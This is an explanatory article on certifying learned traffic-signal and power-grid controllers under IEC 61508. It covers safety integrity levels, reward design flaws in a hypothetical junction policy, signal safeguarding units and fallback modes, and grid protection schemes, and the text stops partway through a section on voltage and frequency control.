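# Certifying learned controllers for road traffic and utility grids under IEC 61508

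## What IEC 61508 asks for, and what a learned controller is

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic or software-driven equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in 1998 and the second in 2010, and has since circulated a draft of the third for comment (IEC, 2025). The second edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), has seven parts. Anyone who claims compliance must follow Parts 1 to 4, which cover general requirements, systems and hardware, software, and definitions. Parts 5 to 7 give guidance. Process plants, railways, machinery and cars have sector standards that build on IEC 61508, which applies directly in sectors without their own standard.

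A learned controller is software that issues or recommends control actions and gets its behaviour from training instead of written rules. Nobody had such software in mind when IEC 61508 was published in 1998, but the concerns it raises are older than the standard. Until the 1980s, engineers built safety logic out of electromechanical relays. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety*, a university textbook chapter, that when programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that software belonged in a safety system. Software was less transparent than wiring and too easy to change, its faults could stay hidden until a rare operating condition exposed them, and there was no accepted way of developing it. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to settle those doubts. It settled them largely through procedure, by requiring developers to specify what the software must do, build it by disciplined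 methods, and check each step against the previous one.

### Equipment, hazards and safety functions

IEC 61508 starts with a machine or installation that can cause harm, such as a motor, a substation or a signalled junction, and calls it the equipment under control. A control system takes signals from the process or from an operator and makes the equipment run as its owner wants. Part 4 defines the equipment and the control system separately but counts the risk from both together, before any protection is added.

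A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an occurrence that may lead to harm. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the spinning drum and the water are hazards. The hazardous event is someone opening the door mid-cycle, and the outcome ranges from a wet floor to crushed fingers. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, for a specific hazardous event. In a safe state, the risk from the hazard is tolerably low.

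IEC (2005), an introduction to the first edition, uses an electric motor that can overheat to show what counts as functional safety. A thermal sensor in the windings that cuts the power counts because it detects a condition and acts on it. Heat-resistant insulation may protect against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it is passive.

The motor's safe state is "off". Part 4 also allows for equipment that is safe only while something keeps controlling it, such as an aircraft in flight. Designers may put the safety function in a separate protection system or build it into the ordinary control system. This choice largely determines what certifying a learned controller involves, because a control system that includes the safety function must also meet the safety requirements.

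### From hazard analysis to modification

The standard arranges its requirements along a safety lifecycle of sixteen phases, which the motor can illustrate. The owner first draws a boundary around the equipment to be analysed. If the boundary is too tight, the analysis misses hazards that arise between neighbouring systems; Lundteigen warns against analysing a ship's propeller without the engine that turns it. Analysts then carry out the hazard and risk analysis, identifying what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Suppose they find that the motor would overheat and start a fire once in five years, and that the owner can tolerate one such fire in a thousand years. The risk must then be reduced by a factor of 200. Better insulation might provide some of that reduction. The owner allocates the rest to a safety function, here the thermal cut-out, and the size of that share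 determines how dependable the cut-out must be.

Phase 9 records this in the safety requirements specification, which lists each safety function (at what winding temperature the device cuts the power, and how fast) and its required integrity. In phase 10 the manufacturer designs and builds to that specification. Installation and commissioning follow, then validation on site, where engineers confirm that the assembled protection meets the specification. Operation may last ten to thirty years, during which staff test the device, log its failures and recalculate whether it still meets its target. After a modification, even a change of sensor model, work returns to whichever earlier phase the change affects, and the later phases are repeated from there.

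After phase 9, nearly every step compares the system with one document, the safety requirements specification. This suits a thermal cut-out very well but is awkward for software whose detailed behaviour nobody wrote down.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades, 1 to 4, of how dependably a safety function must work. The measure used for the grade depends on how often the function has to act, and Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) describes three modes. In low-demand mode, the function has to act at most once a year, and in high-demand mode, more often. In continuous mode, it keeps the equipment safe as part of normal running. A demand is the arrival of the dangerous condition, so a household smoke alarm is a low-demand device even though its sensor runs constantly.

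For low demand the measure is PFD, the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. For the high-demand and continuous modes it is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. Part 1 sets these bands, to which the last column adds the worst performance that each level still permits:

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high demand or continuous), per hour | Worst case within the level |
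|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ | 1 failure in 10,000 demands, or in about 11,400 years of running |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 demands, or in about 1,140 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 100 demands, or in about 114 years |
| 1 | 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10 demands, or in about 11 years |

If the motor's cut-out has to supply the whole factor of 200, it may fail on one demand in 200. This is a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³, inside the band for SIL 2. The two numerical columns correspond at the dividing line between the modes, which is one demand a year. A function that faces one demand a year and fails on one in a hundred allows one hazardous event a century, or one in a little under a million hours.

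IEC does not allow claims better than 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹ for a single system, because it considers these figures the limit of what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, while railway signalling relies on it. The standard does not cover a system that can provide the necessary risk reduction on its own and needs less than SIL 1 to do so. The SIL for a particular function comes from the risk analysis, not the standard, so an assessor who disagrees with the SIL on a certificate usually has to challenge the analysis.

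### Why software has no failure rate

Hardware earns its place in the table by counting. Contacts weld, capacitors dry out, and across a large population this happens at a steady rate, though nobody can say when a given unit will go. Engineers speak of random hardware failure. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, a talk to a British industry body, the 61508 Association, shows a specimen data sheet for a position sensor with a dangerous, undetected failure rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If technicians test the sensor once a year, a fault that appears between tests lies there for half a year on average, so the chance of finding the sensor dead when it matters is roughly

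PFD ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 9.2 × 10⁻³

which is close to the 9.4 × 10⁻³ printed on the sheet.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in specification, design or procedure, and goes away only when someone changes one of these. Suppose an engineer enters the motor's trip temperature in Fahrenheit where the device expects Celsius. Every motor with that setting lacks protection on every demand, and replacing the device with an identical one does not help. Software itself fails only in this way, because it does not wear out. All copies with the same fault fail when they receive the same input in the same state.

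Reeve argues that systematic failures cannot be quantified, because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. IEC is slightly more careful and writes that their probability "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets a supplier who has met every requirement of the standard treat the target failure measure as achieved, and software certification rests on this convention. IEC bases the requirements on industrial experience and judgement, and gives no way to calculate a failure rate from a development method. The developers of software in a SIL 3 function have used the methods for SIL 3, but nobody has measured the software at fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. That measurement would take tens of millions of hours of failure-free running.

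The numbers are therefore only part of what a SIL means. Each level also carries requirements on how people specify, design, verify and review, as itemis' *SIL (Safety Integrity Level)* explains. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2015), a guide for software assessors, suggests a minimum for SIL 1 and 2 that includes evidence that depends on the tester's judgement, such as black-box testing (checking outputs for chosen inputs without looking at the code). At SIL 3 the evidence should meet objective acceptance criteria where such methods exist, for example a measured share of the code exercised by the tests. SIL 4 calls for the highest rigour available, up to formal proof. Higher levels also call for a more independent assessor. An independent person is enough at SIL 1, but at SIL 4 the standard highly recommends an independent organisation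 and advises against anything less.

### Systematic capability and its three routes

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the switch or valve that acts. Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, which reprints an IEC FAQ answer, states that a SIL is not a property of a system or of any part of one. Suppliers advertise some devices as "SIL 3 capable", which means only that the device is suitable for use in safety functions up to SIL 3.

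The proper grade for a component, which the standard calls an "element", is its systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. Clause 3.5.9 of Part 4 defines this as a measure of confidence that the element's systematic failures are low enough for the SIL with the same number. The grade covers one stated function of the element and holds only if users apply the element as its safety manual instructs. Reeve gives the example of a temperature transmitter with SC 2. Its manual specifies the function as measuring 0 to 100 °C to within 2 °C, and the SC 2 grade covers only that function.

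Reeve's position sensor shows that a component's grade does not settle the SIL of the function that uses it. It too has SC 2, and its PFD of 9.4 × 10⁻³ just fits the SIL 2 band. But a function's PFD is the sum of the PFDs of its sensor, logic and final element. Unless the logic and final element together stay below 6 × 10⁻⁴, a function built on this sensor meets only SIL 1. The design must also satisfy rules on hardware fault tolerance, and the function's SIL is the lowest of the levels allowed by SC, PFD and fault tolerance.

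Redundancy helps only to a limited extent. Two sufficiently independent elements with SC 2 can together count as SC 3, but a third adds nothing more. Two copies of the same program, or of the same trained network, share every systematic fault, so the second copy does not raise the SC.

Clause 7.4.2.2 of Part 2 offers three ways to establish systematic capability:

| Route | What the supplier has to show | Clauses in the 2010 edition |
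|---|---|---|
| 1S, compliant development | The developers followed the standard's lifecycle, with techniques that avoid systematic faults and design features that control the remaining ones | Part 2, 7.4.6 and 7.4.7; Part 3 for software |
| 2S, proven in use | A documented operating history makes dangerous systematic failures sufficiently unlikely in the new use | Part 2, 7.4.10 |
| 3S, assessment of pre-existing software | Software developed outside the standard's process stands up to assessment after the fact | Part 3, 7.4.2.12 and 7.4.2.13 |

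Some guidance still in circulation uses clause numbers from the first edition of IEC 61508, which IEC cancelled in 2010. For example, Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, another reprint of IEC's answers, places the proven-in-use requirements at 7.4.7.6 to 7.4.7.10 of Part 2. A supplier who cites those clause numbers is relying on the cancelled edition.

Route 3S is also narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only pre-existing software. Part 4 defines this as software that already exists and was not developed specifically for the current project. A signal-control product that a vendor trained years ago for general sale could qualify, but a policy that the same vendor trains next month for one junction does not.

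### A learned controller at one junction

A hypothetical crossroads has eight approach lanes and four stages, where a stage is a set of movements that get green together. Every five seconds, a small neural network selects which stage should come next. It takes thirteen numbers as input: the vehicle count from the detector in each lane, four numbers that mark which stage is now green, and the seconds since that stage began. The network multiplies these inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a layer of 32 simple units. It then multiplies the units' outputs by more weights and adds them up to produce a score for each stage, and selects the stage with the highest score. Including the usual constant terms, the whole policy consists of 580 stored numbers.

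The 580 numbers come from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a reward. The developers connect the network to a traffic simulator and define the reward, for instance as minus the number of vehicles waiting at the next decision. A stage's score is meant to estimate the total future reward from choosing it, with each later step counting for 0.9 of the one before. Suppose the network scores stage 2 at −48, the best of the four, and picks it. Five seconds later 14 vehicles are waiting, so the reward is −14, and the best score in the new situation is −30. The estimate for the earlier choice should have been

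−14 + 0.9 × (−30) = −41

and the training program shifts the weights slightly, so that the score comes out nearer −41 the next time. During training the program sometimes picks another stage at random, to find out what would have happened. After some millions of such steps the developers stop and save the weights. Training produces a file of numbers, plus a record (if anyone kept it) of the simulator, the reward and the settings behind it.

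A conventional signal plan, by contrast, consists of explicit timings and rules. A fixed-time plan is a short table that gives the length of each stage in the cycle, such as 35 seconds for stage 1 and 20 for stage 2. A rule-based plan adds conditions, such as ending a green once no vehicle has crossed the detector for three seconds, or serving every waiting vehicle within two minutes. A reviewer can find the two-minute rule in the plan, trace it to a requirement and write a test for it. The 580 weights contain no such rule, so people have to find out by experiment or analysis whether the policy serves every vehicle within two minutes.

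A controller trained on this reward may well never give a green light to a single car waiting on the side road late in a busy evening. If the car never moves, the total penalty for its delay is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Whenever the penalty for stopping the main road is greater than 10, the best choice under this reward is to keep the car at red for as long as the main road stays that busy. The delay becomes a hazard if the driver gives up and crosses on red. The training worked perfectly, but the reward is faulty. This is a systematic fault under IEC 61508 because only a change to the design removes it.

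ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, makes a similar general point, that developing a learned model depends less on a specification and more on the data that define its behaviour. It adds that a model is wrong where the training data miss important cases, and that repeated exposure to common cases can bias it away from rare but real ones. At the crossroads, the rare cases might be a failed detector, a procession or a fire engine.

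The standard covers the weights because Part 4 counts data as part of software. IEC deliberately added the word "data" to an older definition. By the same reading, the training program falls into T3, the strictest of the standard's three classes of development tool. T3 covers tools whose output can contribute to the executable code, including its data. A compiler can also be a T3 tool, but it starts from source code that a person wrote and others can review.

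A good score in simulation is not a PFD either. A developer might report that the policy chose acceptably in 99.9 per cent of simulated situations, which resembles the 10⁻³ at the edge of SIL 3. But a network with fixed weights gives the same answer every time it receives the same thirteen numbers, so its errors recur whenever the same traffic pattern recurs. The percentage depends on the mix of situations in the simulator as much as on the policy, and a junction beside a stadium has a different mix.

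All this assumes that training ends before release. The developers freeze the weights, and the version they tested runs on the street until they issue another, which the lifecycle treats as a modification. A controller can also keep learning in service, adjusting its weights from the traffic it encounters. The software at the junction then differs from the software the assessor examined, even though nobody has issued a modification. ISO/IEC's report warns that such continuous improvement undermines verification and validation, because the behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. Its example scheme for classifying AI components allows learning in service only where segregation prevents the component from affecting any safety function.

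## Finding the safety functions in road traffic control

The 580-weight network at the crossroads needs a SIL if it can turn on two crossing greens together, because it then performs a safety function and has to meet the standard's full requirements. If other equipment between the network and the lamps prevents this, that equipment has to meet most of the requirements instead. The hazard analysis determines this separately for each hazardous event.

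### What can go wrong at a signalled junction

In Europe, the analysis can start from *Traffic signal controllers* (EN 12675, 2017), a functional safety standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). CEN lists four signal failures: no red where traffic should see one, green for conflicting traffic, a wrong sequence of signals, and wrong timing. It adds that other hazards may need attention. People can also get hurt at a junction even when every lamp works as intended, and the last two rows of this table cover such cases.

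| Hazardous event | Existing guard | Can a learned choice of stage cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing streams see green together | Independent check on the lamp outputs | Only if the controller and the check both fail |
| The next green starts before the junction has cleared | Stored clearance times, enforced by the controller and checked independently | Only if both fail |
| A pedestrian green ends too soon | Stored minimum greens, enforced and checked in the same way | Not below the stored minimum |
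| A red lamp fails unseen | Lamp monitoring | No |
| All signals go dark | Supply monitoring and backup power, then priority signs and traffic law | No |
| Someone waits so long that they cross on red | Cycle monitor, where the owner has specified one | Yes |
| A queue reaches a level crossing or a motorway | Queue detectors, a link to the railway equipment, a special signal programme | Yes |

The long wait is the fault that the crossroads network could learn from its reward. Conventional equipment partly guards against it. *Neubau der Lichtsignalanlagen Kunigundenstraße und Hopfengartenstraße in Lauf an der Pegnitz*, a Bavarian town's tender for two sets of signals, requires a cycle monitor inside the controller that shuts the signals down after a preset time. A second monitor reports a fault if the programme sticks or the cycle exceeds its maximum length. A learned controller may have no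 cycle, so someone has to restate the rule, for example as a limit on how long any waiting movement can go without a green. That limit belongs in the safety requirements specification.

Queues are a harder case. If a junction lies 40 metres beyond a level crossing, about six cars fit between them, and a seventh would stand on the track. Before a train arrives, the railway equipment has to interrupt the normal signal programme and give the cars on the crossing a green light. A queue at a motorway exit can similarly extend back into a motorway lane. The crossroads reward subtracts one for each waiting vehicle wherever it stands, so it penalises a car stopped in a motorway lane no more than a car in a side street. The reward therefore doesn't train the network to treat them differently, and equipment that only checks the lamps can't detect the queue.

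### From the chosen stage to the lamps

Engineers calculate a clearance time for every pair of conflicting movements, which is the shortest permitted gap between the end of one green and the start of the other. Suppose the last car on the main road crosses its stop line 3 seconds after green ends and needs another 3.6 seconds to travel 36 metres and get clear. The first car from the side road reaches the conflict point 1.8 seconds after its own green begins. The gap must be at least

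3 + 3.6 − 1.8 = 4.8 seconds

which the engineer rounds up to 5. Pedestrians need much longer. Someone who steps off the kerb in the last instant of green takes 10 seconds to walk 12 metres at 1.2 metres per second. The results go into a matrix, and a separate list holds the minimum green for each signal group, meaning each set of signal heads that always show the same thing.

Suppose that stage 1 has a minimum green of ten seconds and the network selects stage 2 after five. The controller keeps stage 1 green until the ten seconds are up. It then shows yellow for a fixed time, which nobody may change under Lauf's tender, and withholds the next green until the clearance time has run. *CDC-LSA* (2019), the signal specification of Luxembourg's roads administration, requires the equipment to delay any change that would break a stored limit. It classes this correction as a minor fault, which produces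 a message while the signals keep running. A network that often selects stages too early would therefore produce repeated fault messages, and an assessor should ask for them.

Luxembourg requires a second device, a safeguarding unit, as the last link before the signal heads, with its own processor and an electrically separate memory. It reads the state of each signal at the outputs of the lamp switches and compares it with stored conflicts and times. This safety monitor is conventionally engineered and can override the controller. It needs no information about why the controller chose a stage, so it is as effective against a neural network as against a faulty timer. If it finds two conflicting greens, a missing red that should be holding back a conflicting stream, or a clearance time cut short, it must take the signals out of normal operation within 200 milliseconds, during which a car at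 50 km/h travels less than three metres.

Lamp failures need more judgement, because when one red lamp in four fails, drivers may still see enough of the others. Lauf asks for a configurable reaction, from a simple report to a shutdown, when one red, all reds or some logical combination of them has failed. A dim lamp can be harder to detect than a dead one because it still draws current, so a monitor that measures current can register it as healthy. Luxembourg therefore requires each LED insert to switch itself off permanently when its light falls below the permitted minimum.

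North American cabinets contain a separate conflict monitor. The *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit*, a three-channel model, reads the green, yellow, red and walk signals at the terminals where the street wiring begins. According to EDI's *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual*, which covers the same unit, a conflict normally must last about 350 milliseconds before the monitor trips. A faulty signal that flickers on for 100 milliseconds in every 200 would never reach that threshold, so the monitor also adds up recurring pulses and trips after 1 to 10.4 seconds, depending on the pattern. It then stays in fault mode until a button or external signal resets it.

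None of this equipment can check whether the stored times are correct. Luxembourg's safeguarding unit has to detect corrupted data and data meant for another junction. But if the engineer measured 24 metres where the true distance was 36, the calculation gives 3.6 seconds, rounded up to 4. If that figure is entered in both devices, their stored values match despite the error.

The safeguarding unit does not monitor the detectors either. In Luxembourg, detectors must report hardware faults, fluttering signals and permanent occupancy to the control logic, which must then respond suitably. In a conventional programme, an engineer writes that response. The crossroads network has thirteen numerical inputs, none of which indicates detector health, and it processes them all as if they were correct. Its developers need conventional code in front of the network that recognises a failed detector and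 switches control to another programme.

### The standards and the level they ask for

EN 12675 defines classes of fault check, and each country chooses among them. National requirements also determine which faults count as major, meaning that they end normal operation. CEN confirmed the standard in July 2024. Its electrical companion, EN 50556, *Road traffic signal systems* (2018), was published by CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, and covers design, testing, installation and maintenance. Neither standard lists IEC 61508 among the standards that a user must apply with it. EN 50556 refers instead to two railway signalling standards, EN 50129 and EN 50159.

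National standards introduce SILs. In Germany, the VDE 0832 series adds the national requirements. VDE (2019), a superseded edition of Part 110, contains a risk graph, a chart used to derive a SIL under IEC 61508 from the features of a hazard. It also has a separate clause on signals near protected level crossings. The current edition, VDE's *Road traffic signal systems* (2023), specifies which EN 12675 and EN 50556 classes apply in Germany. DIN (2023) lists the railway standard EN 50129 among its references.

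DIN's *Road traffic signal systems* (2016), Part 500 of the series, covers software for safe signalling and its monitoring, including operating systems and software development tools. It also covers traffic management systems, which include variable speed limits and lane signals over motorways. If a neural network's weights count as safety-related in either setting, the program that trains it is hard to exclude from the standard's scope.

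Buyers typically ask for SIL 3. Luxembourg requires it separately for the controller and the safeguarding unit, each with a certificate from an independent test institute. For the self-switching lamp, Luxembourg requires SIL 2, with SIL 3 as a possible target. Lauf requires proof of SIL 3 for the controller. Manufacturers also build to SIL 3. SWARCO's *ITC-3 Traffic Controller* describes two redundant safety processors designed to that level, plus independent supervision of conflicting greens.

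Protection against conflicting greens operates continuously, so PFH is the natural measure. A city with 1,000 junctions accumulates 8.76 million hours of operation a year. If the equipment were at the upper limit for SIL 3, 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, there would be about 0.9 dangerous failures a year across the city. At the upper limit for SIL 2, 10⁻⁶ an hour, there would be about nine.

North American practice specifies the equipment directly instead of using SILs. NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021), the current edition of the manufacturers' standard TS 2, covers the conflict monitor (now called a malfunction management unit) and its data channel to the controller. Anyone who wants to claim a SIL for a cabinet built to TS 2 has to develop the whole argument, starting with the hazard analysis.

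A safety certificate can have a narrow scope. TÜV Rheinland's *Functional safety of the signal safeguarding facilities* (2023) certifies safeguarding equipment made by Yunex, a German signal manufacturer, against the European and German standards and SIL 3. It lists six circuit boards, four of them with firmware versions, but no traffic control strategy. It is valid only while the equipment stays unchanged and the user follows a separate list of application conditions.

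Yunex Traffic's *sX* (2022), the manufacturer's brochure for the same controller family, describes a programming interface through which certified partners can connect their own control applications. A learned controller could connect this way without becoming part of the certified object, if the application conditions allow it. The brochure also advertises over-the-air firmware updates. Updating the firmware on one of the four listed boards would replace the version that TÜV Rheinland assessed, so a buyer should compare the installed versions with the certificate.

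CENELEC provides a test for classifying the weights. It divides the data that adapt a controller to its site into traffic safety data, which directly affect road users' safety, and other data, which cannot be changed in a way that creates unacceptable danger. Clearance times are clearly safety data. Different weights could give a side road too little green time or let a queue grow back over a railway. The weights therefore seem to belong with the other data only if the network just selects stages, the equipment described above enforces the limits, and either conventional equipment also guards against those two events or the hazard analysis shows that they cannot occur at the site.

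### Learned and AI-advised control on real streets

Deployed systems differ mainly in how directly their learned components control the signals. Google's Green Light has the least direct control. Its models use driving patterns from Google Maps to find junctions where traffic stops unnecessarily, and recommend changes to the signal timing, such as better coordination between neighbouring junctions. A city engineer reviews each recommendation and enters the accepted ones into an ordinary signal plan, so no learned component runs at the roadside. In October 2023, when the project was live at 70 junctions in 12 cities, Google reported a potential for up to 30 per cent fewer stops and 10 per cent lower emissions, based on early figures. These are best-case results from Google's evaluation of its own product.

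Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University, builds a schedule in real time for the vehicles approaching each junction. It uses the schedule to decide when to extend or end the current green, and sends the expected outflow to neighbouring junctions. The roadside controller still enforces the minimum and maximum greens and the change from one stage to the next. In a 2012 pilot at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, the developers reported that travel times were about 25 per cent shorter and waiting times about 40 per cent shorter in test drives under Surtrac than under the existing timing plans. Surtrac finds its schedules with an explicit algorithm that a reviewer can read, so it is not a learned controller, although it is often called AI. It is relevant here because a learned policy could connect to the roadside controller in the same way.

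VivaCity, a British traffic sensor company, built the system closest to the crossroads example. It trained control software in simulation by reinforcement learning, and in 2020 it began using the software on live signals in Greater Manchester with the local transport authority. The software chooses signal stages based on what roadside cameras detect, while the signal controller enforces the minimum green and clearance times.

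Such trials usually measure stops, delay and emissions, and measuring safety would take a very long trial. Suppose nine junctions average one injury crash each per year. Chance alone moves the yearly total of nine up or down by about three, so a one-year trial could not reveal a 20 per cent change, which is fewer than two crashes. A good trial result is evidence that the controller moves traffic well, but to support a safety claim the certifier has to go back to the hazard table and the equipment behind it.

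Remote control adds loss of the connection to the events in that table. Lauf requires the roadside controller to take over automatically when the central system fails, using a stored calendar of programmes and a satellite clock to stay synchronised with neighbouring controllers. VDE (2025), a newer part of the 0832 series, extends the rules beyond the roadside cabinet to central control systems and everything connected to them by data transmission, from planning to disposal. A learned controller in a data centre would fit that description if it sent commands to German signals.

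### Whether a flashing or dark junction is safe

When the safeguarding unit trips, the motor from the earlier example would be off, but a junction would still have traffic on it. CEN defines the failure mode of a signal controller as flashing yellow or no signals at all. Luxembourg requires flashing yellow, in principle on every approach. Lauf calls for the side roads to flash and allows all signals to be off only where the German rules strictly require it. *Flashing Operation*, from the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), instead prescribes flashing red on all approaches after a malfunction. Flashing red makes every driver stop before going on, while flashing yellow lets drivers on the priority road continue with caution.

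A safe state is safe with respect to a particular hazard. Flashing signals work well against conflicting greens, because no one at the junction is misled into thinking the way is clear. But they no longer separate crossing traffic. Pedestrians also lose their green, and blind pedestrians lose the accompanying sound. This is a good reason for the division into major and minor faults, because shutting down the signals for a fault that does not endanger traffic would add risk for no benefit.

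Limited crash evidence also suggests that flashing signals carry some risk. Many American cities used to switch quiet junctions to flashing at night. A 2002 study of 19 junctions by Stanley Polanis, a traffic engineer in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, found that right-angle crashes during the night hours fell sharply after the city returned the signals to normal operation. Cities tend to make such changes where the crash record is bad, so some of those junctions would have improved by chance anyway. Planned flashing on an empty street at night is also a milder case than a sudden switch to flashing in the evening rush, and the study does not give a crash rate for flashing caused by a tripped monitor.

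Darkness is worse, since an unlit signal gives no warning and at night a driver may miss the junction. Many American states treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, while in Germany drivers follow the priority signs on the signal posts. Luxembourg's rules are meant to keep signals from going dark often or for long. The controller must keep running through supply dips of up to 40 milliseconds and restart by itself when the voltage recovers, and backup power must last long enough to report the failure to the control centre. Darkness is sometimes the better choice, though. If a cable fault lights a green lamp while the junction is flashing yellow, an emergency switch has to cut the power.

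Near a railway, the order of events also matters. TxDOT allows signals to flash while a train is passing through the crossing, but the queue must be off the track before the train arrives. If the junction starts flashing a minute before then, it can no longer give those cars a green. Flashing is therefore not always a safe state near a railway, and a certifier who accepts it for a whole city has probably overlooked this case.

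A learned controller could also trigger the fallback more often, and at many junctions at once. A hardware fault usually trips one monitor. If a city runs the same network everywhere and it makes bad decisions in heavy snow, many junctions may trip their cycle monitors on the same evening, when the police can staff only a few of them. Flashing should therefore not be the first response to a bad decision by the network. The equipment already supports a less disruptive response, since Yunex's controller has a separate processor that can take over control and Lauf's has stored programmes. At the crossroads, a 90-second fixed-time plan would be enough. It serves the side road in every cycle, keeps the pedestrian greens, and needs none of the network's thirteen inputs.

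## Finding the safety functions in utility grids

The boundary of the hazard analysis matters even more for an electricity grid than for a junction. If an analyst draws it around one large transformer, the hazards are overheating, fire and live metal, and disconnecting the transformer deals with nearly all of them. If the boundary includes the whole network, the hazards also include a blackout, which the same disconnection can start because the power the transformer was carrying shifts immediately to its neighbours.

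Suppose three parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 60 MW each to a city. If one trips, the other two carry 90 MW each and the city's supply continues. If a second trips before operators have reduced the flow, the last line takes 180 MW, its own protection disconnects it, and the city loses power. Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, keeping enough margin that the loss of any one element does not overload the rest. The margin can vanish quickly. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, describes a case in which a broken wire tripped a 400 kV line, and within a couple of minutes an unexpected drop in generation was overloading other lines.

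Grid control has several layers, which differ in how fast they act and in whether anyone can stop a bad command.

| Layer | Time to act | What a learned component would output | Stage of the examples below | What can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | About 0.1 seconds | Trip this circuit breaker, or don't | Research | Nothing in time. A backup relay can supply a missed trip but cannot undo a false one |
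| Automatic emergency schemes | Fractions of a second to several seconds | Which loads or generators to disconnect | Simulation | Nothing in time, unless conventional logic must agree before the breakers open |
| Voltage and frequency control | Seconds to minutes | Settings for generators, transformers and other equipment | Prototype in a control centre | Limits in each plant's own controller, and operators where there is time |
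| Dispatch advice | Minutes to a day | Switching or generation changes to consider | Operator tools and simulated competitions | The operator |

### Protective relays

A protective relay measures current and voltage at one place and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, such as a tree touching a line. It can fail by missing a fault, which may leave a live wire on the ground, or by tripping a healthy line. Under Part 4 of IEC 61508, only the missed fault is a dangerous failure. A false trip is a "safe failure", because tripping most machines just stops them.

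This convention can reward the wrong relay. One of the standard's hardware measures is the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either safe or caught by the device's own diagnostics. Suppose a relay has 500 safe failures per billion hours, 300 dangerous ones that its diagnostics catch and 100 dangerous ones that they miss. The fraction is

(500 + 300) ÷ 900 = 89%

For a complex device without redundancy, that limits the safety function to SIL 1. If the manufacturer changes the design so that false trips double, the fraction becomes

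(1,000 + 300) ÷ 1,400 = 93%

and the limit rises to SIL 2. Around the transformer this makes sense. For the network it is perverse, because every false trip uses up N-1 margin.

Relay engineers use other standards. The IEC 60255 series sets requirements for the accuracy, operating time and testing of each protection function, and for electrical safety and immunity to interference. In North America, the mandatory standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) cover matters such as relay maintenance (PRC-005) and relay settings, which must not trip a line under heavy but acceptable load (PRC-023). Neither group of standards grades relays by SIL.

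Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise faults from simulated and recorded waveforms. One attractive use is detecting a broken conductor on dry ground, which draws so little current that an ordinary overcurrent relay may not react. The conductor can electrocute people or start a fire, so IEC 61508 fits this use well. The consequences of an error depend on how engineers connect the network to the breaker. Errors cause false trips if the network can only add trips to those of the ordinary relay, but they can also leave a faulty line live if it can block that relay. An assessor should therefore examine the trip circuit before the test results.

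### Automatic emergency schemes

When demand exceeds generation, frequency falls, and below a certain point power stations disconnect to avoid damage. Automatic load shedding is meant to restore the balance before that happens. In continental Europe, the EU's network code on emergency and restoration requires it to begin at 49.0 Hz, one hertz below normal, and to continue in steps down to 48.0 Hz. NERC's PRC-006 covers the equivalent programmes in North America.

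Other schemes respond to particular events, for example by disconnecting a power station when two specified lines trip. NERC calls these remedial action schemes, and under PRC-012 the regional reliability coordinator must review a new or functionally modified one before it enters service. Planners must also examine what happens if the scheme operates when it should not, so a false trip counts as a hazard. These requirements are closer to a system-level safety assessment than anything in the relay standards. A learned scheme would have to pass the same review, and retraining would presumably count as a functional modification.

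The argument for learning is that fixed schemes disconnect feeders from a preset list, wherever the trouble started. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, applies deep reinforcement learning to emergency control in its HADREC project. In related work from 2019, Qiuhua Huang and colleagues trained a policy to shed load after a short circuit. Such faults can stall air-conditioner motors, which then draw heavy current and keep the voltage low. The policy took voltages at several substations as input and repeatedly selected whether to disconnect another block of load at each. Its reward penalised both slow voltage recovery and the amount of load shed. The team tested it on a simulated 39-bus network, where a bus is a point at which lines, generators and loads connect.

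The reward penalizes leaving customers without power, much as the crossroads reward penalized waiting. If the penalty is too high, the policy sheds load too late, and if it is too low, the policy blacks out districts that would have recovered by themselves. Field data can do little to correct either error, because severe disturbances are rare. The policy learns how motors stall almost entirely from the assumptions that the simulator's developers built into it.

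### Voltage and frequency control

Frequency is common to a whole interconnected grid, and generators help hold it steady by automatically raising output when it falls. Voltage varies from place to place, and controlling it depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Generators, transformers with adjustable ratios (tap changers) and shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) all help control voltage.

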